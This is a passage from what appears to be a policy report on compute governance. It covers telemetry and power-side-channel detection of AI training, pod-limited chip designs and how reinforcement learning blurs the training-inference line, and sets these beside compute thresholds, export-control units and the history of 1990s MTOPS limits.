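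*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes chips that would enforce the declaration themselves. Each chip would run in a training or an inference mode, and its owner would need authorization to use restricted functions. In principle, this would separate pre-training from serving. But a chip locked in inference mode could still generate the attempts used in reinforcement learning, while a few unlocked chips elsewhere updated the model.

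### Watching the chips at work

Training leaves physical traces that inference doesn't. Inference needs one forward pass to calculate an output from an input. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, and then updates the parameters. This extra work changes a chip's pattern of power use over time.

Researchers have tested whether software can recognize these patterns:

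| Study | What they measured | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weiss and colleagues (2022) | Technical records from servers | Over 3,000 AI jobs at MIT | 95 percent accuracy across ten model architectures |
| Rahman and Tajdari (2026) | Nine sensor readings per second from each chip | 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia models | 98.2 percent accuracy, training or not |
| Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) | Current in a chip's power cables, 10 million times per second | 930 five-second recordings from one H200 | 97 percent accuracy: training, inference or non-AI |

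The 2022 study, which Heim and colleagues cite, used software to identify a model's architecture, not to determine whether the model was training. The two 2026 studies are more relevant.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used software to detect training from readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as temperature, power and memory use. These readings don't expose the model or its data, and collecting them doesn't slow the work. The software recognized 98.9 percent of the training that was new to it and wrongly flagged 3.1 percent of other work. When the researchers developed the software without data from one type of chip and then tested it on that type, accuracy was at least 99.8 percent.

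In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200 chip. They ran 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, along with 25 non-AI workloads, and tested their software on models that hadn't been used to develop it. The clearest sign of training was the parameter update, when the chip draws less power because it is moving data. A probe gives the regulator readings that don't come from the operator's software, but someone has to install it and protect it from tampering.

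If these error rates held at a large site, a regulator wouldn't have to watch every chip. In a random sample of 100 chips from the 110,000-chip site, the first study's software would flag about 99 during pre-training and about 3 while the site served users. The sample would therefore distinguish the last two cases, which a threshold can't separate.

Reinforcement learning would fall in between. If a site used separate chips for generating and updating, in the proportions Reflection used, the software would flag 18 to 23 of the 100. That is enough to distinguish the site from one that only serves users. But a site that served users with four-fifths of its chips and trained a small, unrelated model with the rest would give about the same result.

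Scher and Thiergart suggest watching for changes to a model's parameters in memory, which they thought might be feasible within three years. This could help distinguish a server that answers users, which can keep the same parameters for weeks, from one that generates attempts for reinforcement learning, which has to load new ones repeatedly. They are less hopeful about numerical precision as a marker, since developers also train large models at 8 bits.

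The published results are far from a working inspection system. Rahman and Tajdari used machines with no more than eight chips, and the training runs they list don't include reinforcement learning. They also didn't test servers that handle many users at once, as most chips at a commercial inference site do. For training, Gargiulo and Kulp only fine-tuned existing models on one chip. Disguising the workloads lowered detection rates in both 2026 studies, although the researchers recovered much of the loss by training their software on disguised examples.

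Even a low error rate produces many false alarms across a large fleet. The company with 200 inference sites has 200,000 chips, so a rate of 3.1 percent would wrongly flag about 6,000 chips at any moment. A regulator could ignore isolated alarms and respond only when thousands of linked chips appeared to be training at the same time. O'Gara and colleagues list similar signs of frontier training, including the number of chips, steady high speeds and the pattern of communication between chips.

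Measuring the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic wouldn't be enough to identify training. Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 non-training configurations and found that 35 percent had a ratio typical of training. Reading a long prompt was one of the closest matches, because the chips can process all its tokens together. Rahman and Tajdari's software had to analyze how the readings changed over time.

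*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed how to reliably distinguish training from inference as an unsolved question. The 2026 studies make some progress on it for conventional training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the two workloads may become harder to tell apart as they grow more alike.

### Chips that can connect only in small groups

A regulator could also make it impossible to assemble a large training cluster from certain hardware. In a 2024 working paper for RAND, a US research institute, Kulp and colleagues proposed a "fixed set," in which a chip can exchange data quickly only with a small group of chips chosen in advance. As O'Gara and colleagues explain, the chips in each group, or pod, would have only slow links to anything outside it, and they would check one another's identity and stop working if they detected unauthorized changes.

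Suppose each pod has 72 B300s and an outside link of 10 Gbit/s. The link would hardly slow down serving users, since a token is a few bytes of text and 100,000 tokens per second need only a few megabits per second. Standard pre-training would be far too slow, because for a model of Beam's size, with about 500 billion parameters, exchanging 16-bit gradients would take about 800 seconds after each training step, and the step itself might take five seconds.

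This is the most direct way to separate the last two cases. If the 110,000-chip site had consisted of such pods, the company could have served users there but couldn't have pre-trained a frontier model by standard methods. A regulator could then have exempted the site without monitoring what every chip was doing.

But pod size is hard to choose. One of DeepSeek's groups of 144 chips would not fit in a 72-chip pod, so the company would have to rearrange its system and might serve fewer users with the same chips. Larger pods would allow more efficient serving but also larger training runs. Chips also break, and O'Gara and colleagues say it is unclear how an owner could replace them securely in a group whose membership is fixed.

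A proposed alternative would have a regulator set an adjustable cap on the number of chips that can connect to each other. An owner could then get permission for a larger cluster without buying new hardware. But the chips would need a secure way to receive and enforce changes to the cap, and data centers use many different kinds of networks.

Training methods that exchange data less often weaken both versions. The methods that cut traffic 400-fold in the trillion-parameter example would reduce the Beam-sized model's bandwidth needs to about 4 Gbit/s, less than half the capacity of the pod's outside link. The limit would still make training less efficient. At 72 chips per pod, 110,000 chips make about 1,530 pods, and extending Epoch AI's estimate to that many pods suggests that training across them would take about four times as much computation as training in one cluster.

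*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) expects fixed sets to bring modest benefits in the near term and recommends combining them with limits on total computation. Fixed sets would restrict reinforcement learning even less, because only the chips that update the model need a large, fast cluster. At 10 Gbit/s, a pod could receive a new 8-bit copy of the Beam-sized model in about seven minutes, then generate attempts until the next copy arrived.

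### How reinforcement learning blurs the line

Developers now arrange generation and updating in several ways, and each would look different to a regulator. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes training software that uses separate groups of chips for the two tasks. The generating chips pause only to load new parameters, so they look much like servers with unusually frequent model updates. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the same chips do both tasks, interrupting generation to update the model once they have produced enough attempts.

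When chips alternate between generation and updating, time is wasted because each task has to wait for the other. In one example from *CTRL* (2026), updating took 39 percent of each cycle and switching took 5 percent, which left 56 percent for generation. *CTRL* proposes running both tasks on every chip at once. In a test with four H100s, this kept the chips active 96 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent when two chips generated and two updated.

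These engineering choices could determine whether a law applies. Suppose two developers each use 110,000 H100s for reinforcement learning, and the law counts only chips that update a model. The first developer uses four chips to generate outputs for every one that updates the model, so only 22,000 chips count, with a combined peak of 2.2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The second uses every chip for both tasks, so all 110,000 count and that developer exceeds the limit, even though both could produce equally capable models.

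Counting the total operations in a training run also gives its stages unequal weight. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a model trained on up to 512 chips, which ran at 21 percent of their peak speed in pre-training and 8 percent in a later stage. The final stages, such as fine-tuning, also used the chips poorly because the model generated text one token at a time and the chips often had to stop and synchronize. An hour of these later stages therefore adds fewer operations to the total than an hour of pre-training on the same hardware.

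In Beam's training, the later stage, reinforcement learning, probably used several times more chip time than pre-training. Pre-training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, by the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token, counting only the parameters that the model uses for each token. The 6,144 chips would need about a week to do this at 40 percent utilization, or two weeks at 20 percent. Reinforcement learning occupied 10,500 chips for four weeks, which is as much chip time as 48 days of pre-training.

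Reasoning models also need more computation for ordinary inference, because they write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. If such a model writes 10,000 tokens where an older one wrote 500, the chips generate 20 times as much text for one question. The extra computation can improve the answer without changing the model's parameters, so a developer can get better performance from hardware used only for inference.

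### How developers divide their computing power

Estimates of the split between training and inference differ widely, partly because they measure different things. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, roughly $5 billion of it on research and training and $2 billion on serving users. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) reports a similar share for the industry, with training using nearly 70 percent of AI data center capacity, but takes the figure from other publications.

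*Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) cites estimates, made before most people used chatbots, that inference accounts for 35 to 60 percent of the energy used for machine learning. It also cites a projection by Schneider Electric, which sells data center equipment, that inference will make up 85 percent of AI computing load by 2028.

ABI Research's *Cloud AI External Workload Capacity Consumption by Type* (2026) forecasts a much slower change, with inference overtaking training in cloud capacity only by 2033. For 2035, it forecasts more than 45 gigawatts for inference and more than 35 for training. That would put inference at about 56 percent of the total, far below Schneider Electric's figure for 2028. ABI covers only cloud capacity, so the two forecasts aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is too wide for a regulator to rely on either one.

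It also isn't clear how these estimates classify reinforcement learning. If a developer uses 80 percent of its reinforcement learning chips for generation, counting that work as inference instead of training could change the split a great deal. A company could report its training and inference numbers honestly and still give a regulator the wrong idea of how much hardware it used to improve its models.

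*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests dividing a developer's computing power into more categories, including pre-training, later training stages, experiments, evaluation, internal inference and service to outside users. According to the paper, companies probably already track this information closely to manage their costs. The paper doesn't give actual figures for each category's share, and searches found no complete breakdown published by a frontier developer.

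### Should inference be exempt?

The main argument for an exemption is that most inference supports ordinary services, such as translation and customer support. If regulators applied rules for frontier training to every inference site, the company with 200 small sites would face inspections and paperwork even though none of those sites could train a frontier model in a reasonable time.

Training and inference also raise different concerns. Training can produce abilities that nobody has tested, but if a developer has already tested a model, a regulator may learn little from inspecting each place where it runs. MIRI's draft treaty reflects this distinction by allowing inference, although it would still require large clusters to be in monitored facilities.

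The first argument against an exemption is that inference hardware can run many AI agents. Generating a token takes about two operations for each parameter the model uses. Beam uses 23.4 billion parameters per token, so the 110,000-chip site could generate about 230 million tokens per second if it achieved 10 percent of its peak, enough for 4.7 million agents writing 50 tokens per second each. With a model ten times as large, the site could run 470,000 agents. These figures leave out the computation needed to read documents and long conversations, so the real numbers would be lower, but a single site could still run more agents than most companies have employees.

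Whether that matters depends on the purpose of the rule. A rule meant only to find places where someone could pre-train a frontier model can ignore most small inference sites. But if legislators also worry about large numbers of agents carrying out cyberattacks or doing AI research, they also need to measure inference capacity. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* says that a shift toward internal inference, especially relative to inference for outside users, could mean AI systems are doing more of a company's research. Regulators would not see this shift if the rule exempted all inference.

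An exemption would also leave out hardware that directly supports training. The developer with separate groups of chips could put its 88,000 generating chips in "inference" facilities and report only the 22,000 that update the model. *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators* says large reinforcement learning jobs increasingly need to combine chips from several clusters, so developers have ordinary engineering reasons to separate the two groups.

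The case for an exemption is therefore strongest for small sites, which a size threshold already leaves out. It is much weaker for a site that could start training a frontier model next week. Exempting such a site from training duties may be reasonable while it serves users, but the regulator would still need to know that it exists and be told of any change of use.

If legislators want an exemption, they could limit it to "serving outside users" instead of "inference." That would keep reinforcement learning and a company's own research agents within the rule. But the same chips may serve a customer and then the company's own researchers a moment later, so the operator would have to record how much capacity went to each.

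## How should the threshold be set and kept up to date?

A threshold should follow from the purpose of the law. If lawmakers worry about training runs above a certain size, they can calculate how large a cluster must be to finish one in a given time. They then need a unit of measurement that will still work for future chips, and a way to change the threshold as technology improves. US export officials had the same problem with ordinary computers in the 1990s and raised one of their main limits 27-fold in six years.

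### From a training run to a cluster size

The computation a cluster can perform, C, is its peak speed P in FLOP/s multiplied by its utilization U and the time T in seconds:

C = P × U × T

The table applies this formula to three clusters of H100s at 40 percent utilization. The largest is at the limit in the 2023 executive order, and the smallest is at the limit in MIRI's draft treaty.

| Peak FLOP/s | H100s | FLOP in a year | Time to repeat GPT-4's training | Time to perform 10^26 FLOP |
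|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 101,000 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 6 days | 29 days |
| 10^18 | 1,010 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 19 months | 8 years |
| 1.6 × 10^16 | 16 | 2.0 × 10^23 | 100 years | 500 years |

A drafter can derive a threshold by rearranging the formula to P = C / (U × T). Suppose a law should cover any site that could perform 10^26 operations within 90 days. At 40 percent utilization, the threshold would be 3.2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, or about 32,500 H100s. Shortening the period to 30 days raises the threshold to 9.6 × 10^19 FLOP/s, close to the executive order's figure, while extending it to a year lowers the threshold to 7.9 × 10^18 FLOP/s, or about 8,000 H100s.

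The right length of time depends on who might try to stay below the limit. A company is unlikely to spend a year on one training run if a competitor could start later with better chips and finish first. A government with a secret project might be more patient.

The limit also depends on the assumed utilization and numerical precision. Van Berkel puts utilization at up to 70 percent for the most advanced training, which would lower the 90-day limit to 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Developers who train at 8 bits instead of 16 need only half as many H100s, so a limit in 16-bit FLOP/s would have to be half as high to cover them.

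The threshold also depends on its purpose. Suppose lawmakers want to know which sites could run 100,000 AI agents at once, each writing 50 tokens per second with a model that uses 234 billion parameters per token. At two operations per parameter, each agent needs 2.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s. If the chips achieve 10 percent of their peak performance, the threshold is a peak of 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP/s, or about 24,000 H100s. This is close to the 90-day training limit, but the two limits would diverge as models and training methods changed.

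### Which unit should the law use?

Total processing performance (TPP), the unit in US export controls, is a chip's speed in teraflops multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 can do about 494.5 trillion multiply-and-add steps per second at 16 bits. Each step counts as two operations, so the chip's speed is 989 teraflops and its TPP is 15,824. At 64 bits, the result is about 4,300. The regulations use the highest result and exclude speed gains from sparsity.

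A regulator can add up TPP across a cluster or a country. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS has since removed, gave most countries a quota of 790 million TPP. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) puts this at roughly 50,000 high-end AI chips. The same quota would have allowed only about 14,000 B300s, which have a TPP of about 56,000 each.

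The table converts the executive order's limit into five units, assuming the limit refers to 16-bit arithmetic. The spending figure uses the 2025 price of roughly $31,000 per H100.

| Unit | Equivalent of 10^20 FLOP/s | H100s needed | B300s needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP/s at 16 bits | 10^20 | 101,000 | 44,400 |
| TPP | 1.6 billion | 101,000 | 28,600 |
| H100-equivalents at 16 bits | 101,000 | 101,000 | 44,400 |
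| Number of chips | 101,000 | 101,000 | 101,000 |
| Spending on chips | $3.1 billion | 101,000 | Depends on the price |

Fewer B300s are needed to reach the TPP limit because TPP counts the chip's very high 4-bit speed. Counting it makes sense if developers use 4-bit arithmetic for the work the law is meant to cover, but otherwise TPP overstates what the chip can do. H100-equivalents are easier for most readers to picture, but they are only as precise as the conversion. The law would have to specify who publishes the conversion figure for each new chip.

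Counting chips is simpler still. In 2000, US officials considered requiring an export license for any computer with eight or more processors. The General Accounting Office's *Export Controls* (2000), an audit for the US Congress, reports that the main attraction was that the rules wouldn't have to change as processors got faster. But industry advisers pointed out that nobody agreed on what a processor was. The same problem exists today, because a B300 contains two large pieces of silicon in one package and could count as one chip or two. A limit of 101,000 chips would also let an owner of B300s have more than twice the capacity of an owner of H100s.

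Spending is easy to audit, but a company that bought used H100s at half price could get twice the capacity for the same money. Google designs its own chips, so its chip costs aren't comparable with those of Nvidia's customers. A spending threshold would suit a rule based on who can afford to comply better than one based on how much a site can compute.

### Why export controls added performance density

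The Bureau of Industry and Security rewrote its AI chip controls in October 2023, partly to simplify the calculations. The new version covers data center chips with a TPP of at least 4,800. If that had been the only test, a company could have divided a powerful chip into smaller ones and sold them freely. Dividing an H100 design into four would produce chips with a TPP of 3,956 each, and a buyer could reach the original total by ordering four times as many.

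BIS therefore added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimeters. An H100 has an area of 814 square millimeters and a performance density of 19.4. A quarter-size chip has a quarter of the TPP and a quarter of the area, so its density is the same. The rule covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92, so it covers the quarter-size chips. It would not cover a chip one-tenth the size of an H100, because that chip's TPP would be 1,582.

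A threshold for a whole data center doesn't need this test, because adding up the chips' performance gives the same total however a designer divides it among chips. But density could matter if the law ignored weak chips. For example, if it counted only chips with a TPP above 4,800, a hall with 400,000 quarter-size chips would have an official capacity of zero.

### How computer export limits went out of date

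In the 1990s, the United States controlled computer exports by speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) gives the history for the US Congress. The table's limits from 1996 onward are for civilian buyers in a group of about 50 countries that included China, Russia and India. From August 2000, military buyers in those countries had the same limits.

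| Date | Speed above which an export needed a license |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS |
| 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS |
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS |
| July 1999 (announced) | 12,300 MTOPS |
| February 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS |
| January 2002 (announced) | 190,000 MTOPS |

From 1996 to 2002, the limit doubled about every 15 months, but it rarely stayed far ahead of what ordinary buyers could get. By 2004, most new desktop computers reached 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so many of them would have needed a license under the 1996 limit.

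*Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a study for the Commerce and Defense departments, argued that a valid export limit on computer speed must lie between two bounds. Computers below the lower bound were too small, common and widely sold to control. The upper bound was the speed at which important military uses began, because a higher limit would allow the export of machines needed for those uses.

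A study of computer export controls put the lower bound for the threshold at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) in mid-1995. One group of weapons research uses began at about 7,000 MTOPS, and a group of battlefield uses, such as defense against anti-ship missiles, at about 10,000. But the study projected that the lower bound would reach 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997, which would be too high to cover the first group. It recommended reviewing the threshold at least every 12 months.

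Clusters made the problem worse. According to GAO, by 2000 people had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, two and a half times the limit that President Clinton set that August. GAO's report includes a photograph of a cluster in India, one of the countries the limit was supposed to restrict. Scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory told GAO that running a cluster was harder than building one, because users had to do by hand much of the scheduling that a manufacturer's software normally handled. Clusters were therefore imperfect substitutes for supercomputers, but the export limit didn't account for them at all.

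MTOPS was also a poor measure because it depended heavily on a processor's clock rate (the number of cycles it runs per second) and ignored how quickly data moved between the processor, memory and other machines. At a 1997 meeting, experts found that actual performance could differ from the calculated figure by a factor of two.

In December 2005, the countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls, replaced MTOPS with Adjusted Peak Performance (APP). APP counts 64-bit additions and multiplications, weighted by 0.9 for processors with vector instructions (which apply one operation to many numbers) and by 0.3 for other processors. The United States adopted the measure in 2006. In December 2012, the limit for most countries was 3.0 weighted teraflops, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List* (2012).

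APP has become a poor measure of AI performance. A single H100 exceeds the 2012 limit with either weight, but a B300, which is more than twice as fast in 16-bit calculations, reaches only about 1.1 weighted teraflops because Nvidia cut its 64-bit speed. The 2012 list also controlled equipment for linking computers at more than 2 gigabytes per second (16 Gbit/s). An H100 server normally has eight links that are each 25 times as fast.

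### What the limits were protecting

Officials raised the limits mostly because faster computers had become common. In August 2000, they expected eight-processor computers of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available within months, so they chose 28,000. They later raised the limit to 190,000 because a popular type of server would reach that speed with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that the government's report justifying this increase focused on availability.

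But a computer remains just as useful for designing weapons when more people own one. Engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a Cray supercomputer of 958 MTOPS, a small fraction of what a desktop could do a few years later. The law required the president to address all the military uses that a new limit would allow. GAO counted 172 uses that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS and found only 22 of them in the president's report. The Defense Department replied that its reports gave examples and that almost every military activity benefited from some computing.

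Both sides had a point. Officials couldn't control machines that shops sold all over the world, whatever those machines could do. But by describing each increase in the threshold as an update, they avoided saying which military uses they had given up trying to prevent.

Limits that stayed too low also created unnecessary work. In January 2002, the government had a backlog of about 700 inspections of exported computers, and some of those computers were no longer advanced enough to need a license. CISAC's *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, a 1998 follow-up to the 1995 study, concluded that hardware controls were still viable but much weaker than before.

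### Does the same thing apply to AI?

AI chips are harder to replace with ordinary goods than the computers of the 1990s were. The National Academies' *Report of the Subpanel on Computer Technology* (1991) proposed a test to identify computer hardware that had become too common to control. A product qualified if it met six of eight criteria, including production of at least a million units, a price below $25,000, a volume below one cubic meter and several ways to buy it. The panel contrasted such products with supercomputers, which were large, rare and dependent on the manufacturer's support.

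A cluster at the executive order's limit clearly belongs with the supercomputers, because it costs billions of dollars, fills at least one large hall and needs a steady supply of parts. MIRI's limit of sixteen H100s is closer to the other end. At about $250,000 per server, they fail the price test, but each of the two servers takes up less than a cubic meter, and many dealers sell them. The experience of the 1990s is therefore a stronger warning for MIRI's limit than for the executive order's, which is thousands of times higher.

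AI definitions also count machines together, so an owner can't avoid the threshold by building a cluster out of small servers in one hall. The owner can still avoid it by spreading the servers over several sites if the law doesn't count those sites together.

A reporting rule can keep working after changes that would make an export control ineffective. If half the companies in a country own covered clusters, they can still file reports, although the regulator may no longer learn much from them. An export control stops working once buyers can get the same machine elsewhere.

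The method with two bounds works for AI too. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably find sites above about 10,000 H100-equivalents, so a rule that relies on satellites has a lower bound of about 10^19 FLOP/s. If the concern is a 10^26 FLOP training run within 90 days, the upper bound is 3.2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which leaves a little room for a limit between the two. If better training methods halved the computation needed each year for the same result, the upper bound would fall to 10^19 FLOP/s in about 20 months. More efficient chips would close the gap sooner by raising the lower bound, because a site too small for satellites to find could hold more computing capacity. Sales records and inspections could keep the lower bound down by revealing smaller sites.

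### How many sites exceed each limit?

At least four sites exceed 10^20 FLOP/s at 16 bits. Epoch AI puts Colossus 2 at about 1.1 × 10^21 and Amazon's New Carlisle site at 8 × 10^20. The original Colossus reached 2 × 10^20 in March 2025. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was running 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips by December 2025, which would be more than 2 × 10^20.

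The world's total stock of chips sets a maximum. Epoch AI counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips. If they average one H100-equivalent each, which is only a rough assumption, they could fill the following numbers of sites:

| Limit (16-bit FLOP/s) | H100-equivalents per site | Sites known to exceed it | Most sites the world's chips could fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 1,010,000 | At least 1 | 20 |
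| 10^20 | 101,000 | At least 4 | 200 |
| 10^19 | 10,100 | Probably dozens | 2,000 |
| 10^18 | 1,010 | No reliable count | 20,000 |
| More than 16 H100s | 17 | No reliable count | 1.2 million |

The true numbers must be far below these maximums, because the largest sites have many times the minimum number of chips. A better estimate for 10^20 starts with the 96 sites in Epoch AI's database, which hold about 46 percent of the world's AI capacity, or 9.3 million H100-equivalents on the same assumption. If the largest site has 1.1 million and each site is smaller than the one above it by the same percentage, that percentage must be about 12 for the sites to add up to 9.3 million. The third-largest site would then have about 860,000 H100-equivalents, close to New Carlisle's 818,000, and about 20 sites would exceed 10^20.

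Epoch AI is uncertain what share of the world total it covers, which widens the estimate to between 12 and 34. It may also have missed some sites above 10^20, so the worldwide number is probably a few dozen. Most are probably in the United States, which had about 75 percent of the world's high-performance AI computing in 2025, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. They also found that all of Europe's major reported AI data centers together appeared to have less computing power than New Carlisle. A total below New Carlisle's current size would be enough for at most eight European sites above 10^20.

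Public data are too incomplete to usefully estimate how many sites a threshold below 10^19 would cover. Pilz and colleagues' 2025 dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers covered only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of world capacity. Hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner, and if half a million of them were in groups of 17, they would form 29,000 clusters above MIRI's limit. A government considering a low threshold would first have to collect basic information.

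### Should the limit fall or rise over time?

The case for lowering the limit is that developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 with about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4. V3 scored 88.5 percent on the MMLU knowledge test, compared with 86.4 for the original GPT-4. A limit low enough in 2023 to cover every cluster that could train a model with a given dangerous ability would be too high to do so a few years later.

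The case for raising the limit is that computing capacity is growing much faster than any regulator's staff. The largest capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A cluster at 10^20 was among the largest in late 2024, but would now have about 9 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2. A 100-megawatt site with B300s reaches about 10^20, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe a site of that power as large but no longer big enough for frontier training.

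These arguments concern different dangers. If lawmakers fear a specific ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, that ability doesn't become safer when other people's clusters grow, so the limit should fall. If they fear new abilities, those will probably appear first in the models built with the most computation, so the limit can rise as the largest clusters grow. A law will have trouble addressing both dangers with one limit.

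### Ways to update the limit

Suppose the limit is 10^20 today, the largest site grows tenfold in two years, and the computation needed for a given ability halves each year. The table shows how three simple rules would change the limit.

| Rule | Limit in two years | Share of the largest site's capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | 10^20 | 0.9 percent |
| Rises with the largest site | 10^21 | 9 percent |
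| Falls with the computation needed | 2.5 × 10^19 | 0.2 percent |

A fixed number lets a company know years in advance whether a planned site will be covered. It is reasonable for a law that will expire soon, or for a duty so light that covering too many sites does little harm. Otherwise, the legislature has to keep revisiting the number.

An agency can respond faster and consider both dangers, but Goodman and colleagues found that export control officials put off reviews until pressure from industry became intense. Companies press for higher limits, and few people have a business reason to ask for lower ones.

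The US Congress required the president to justify increases and imposed a six-month wait before a new notification level took effect. The wait was too long for such fast-changing technology. The changes announced in February 2000 took effect on August 14, and the government announced another round 16 days later. The justifications also remained weak. A deadline for each review would address the delays. Requiring the agency to publish its estimates of both bounds would make it harder to present a loss of control as a technical update.

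Automatic indexing updates the threshold without requiring a new decision each time. The National Academies' panel called fixed supercomputer limits obsolete in 1991 and suggested tying them to advances in technology. Sandia National Laboratory later proposed setting the limit at a multiple of the speed of a mass-produced processor, with a new determination every six months. A US official told GAO that this approach was flawed because it wasn't based on national security. The same objection applies to an AI limit that rises with the largest site, because that index measures what companies have built rather than what is dangerous. An index of training efficiency would track danger more closely, but researchers would have to agree on how to measure efficiency, and developers keep many of their methods secret.

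The panel also suggested "sunset" provisions, under which controls on a product would end after a set number of years unless an agency objected. It proposed about ten years for products costing $1 million or more and two years for those costing $4,000 or less. A sunset for AI data centers could remove the burden on aging clusters without changing the threshold for new ones. But an old cluster can still train the same models as before, and more capable ones as methods improve, so a sunset makes sense only if the law is meant to cover only the frontier.

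Another option is to cover a fixed number of the largest sites, such as the top 20. Some experts made a similar proposal for export controls in 2000. They suggested requiring a license for any computer fast enough for the Top 500, a public list of the world's most powerful computers, or for a higher position on it. The number of covered sites would never grow, which suits a regulator with a fixed number of inspectors. But the Top 500 is based on results from a public test, and the owners of AI clusters have little reason to take part. A regulator would therefore need reports from many smaller sites to know which ones were in the top 20.

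Rankings also make planning difficult. A company with the 20th-largest site could lose its duties just because a competitor opened a larger one. A developer starting construction today couldn't know how its site would rank in two years.

Setting several thresholds, each with its own requirements, reduces the damage from choosing any one number badly. A government could require a short report at a low threshold, customer checks or security standards at a higher one, and a license only for the largest sites. It could then lower the reporting threshold as training became more efficient and raise the licensing threshold as the largest clusters grew. The AI Diffusion Rule used a version of this approach. According to Perkins Coie, it let a buyer outside the restricted countries receive up to about 1,700 high-end chips a year without a license, but larger orders could need a license or count toward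 a national quota.

Separate tiers also spare smaller sites the delays that licensing can cause. Using a financial model, Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a three-month delay costs a 100-megawatt US data center about $178 million over its lifetime, and a one-year delay costs about $550 million, or 5.5 percent of its value. They warn that these figures depend on many debatable assumptions.

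Tiers give companies more boundaries to dispute and the agency more numbers to maintain. Companies may also build just below each boundary. A developer that needed a license at 10^20 could stop at 9.9 × 10^19, as Colossus might have done by accident in 2024. Under a tiered system, though, the regulator would at least have a report on the site.
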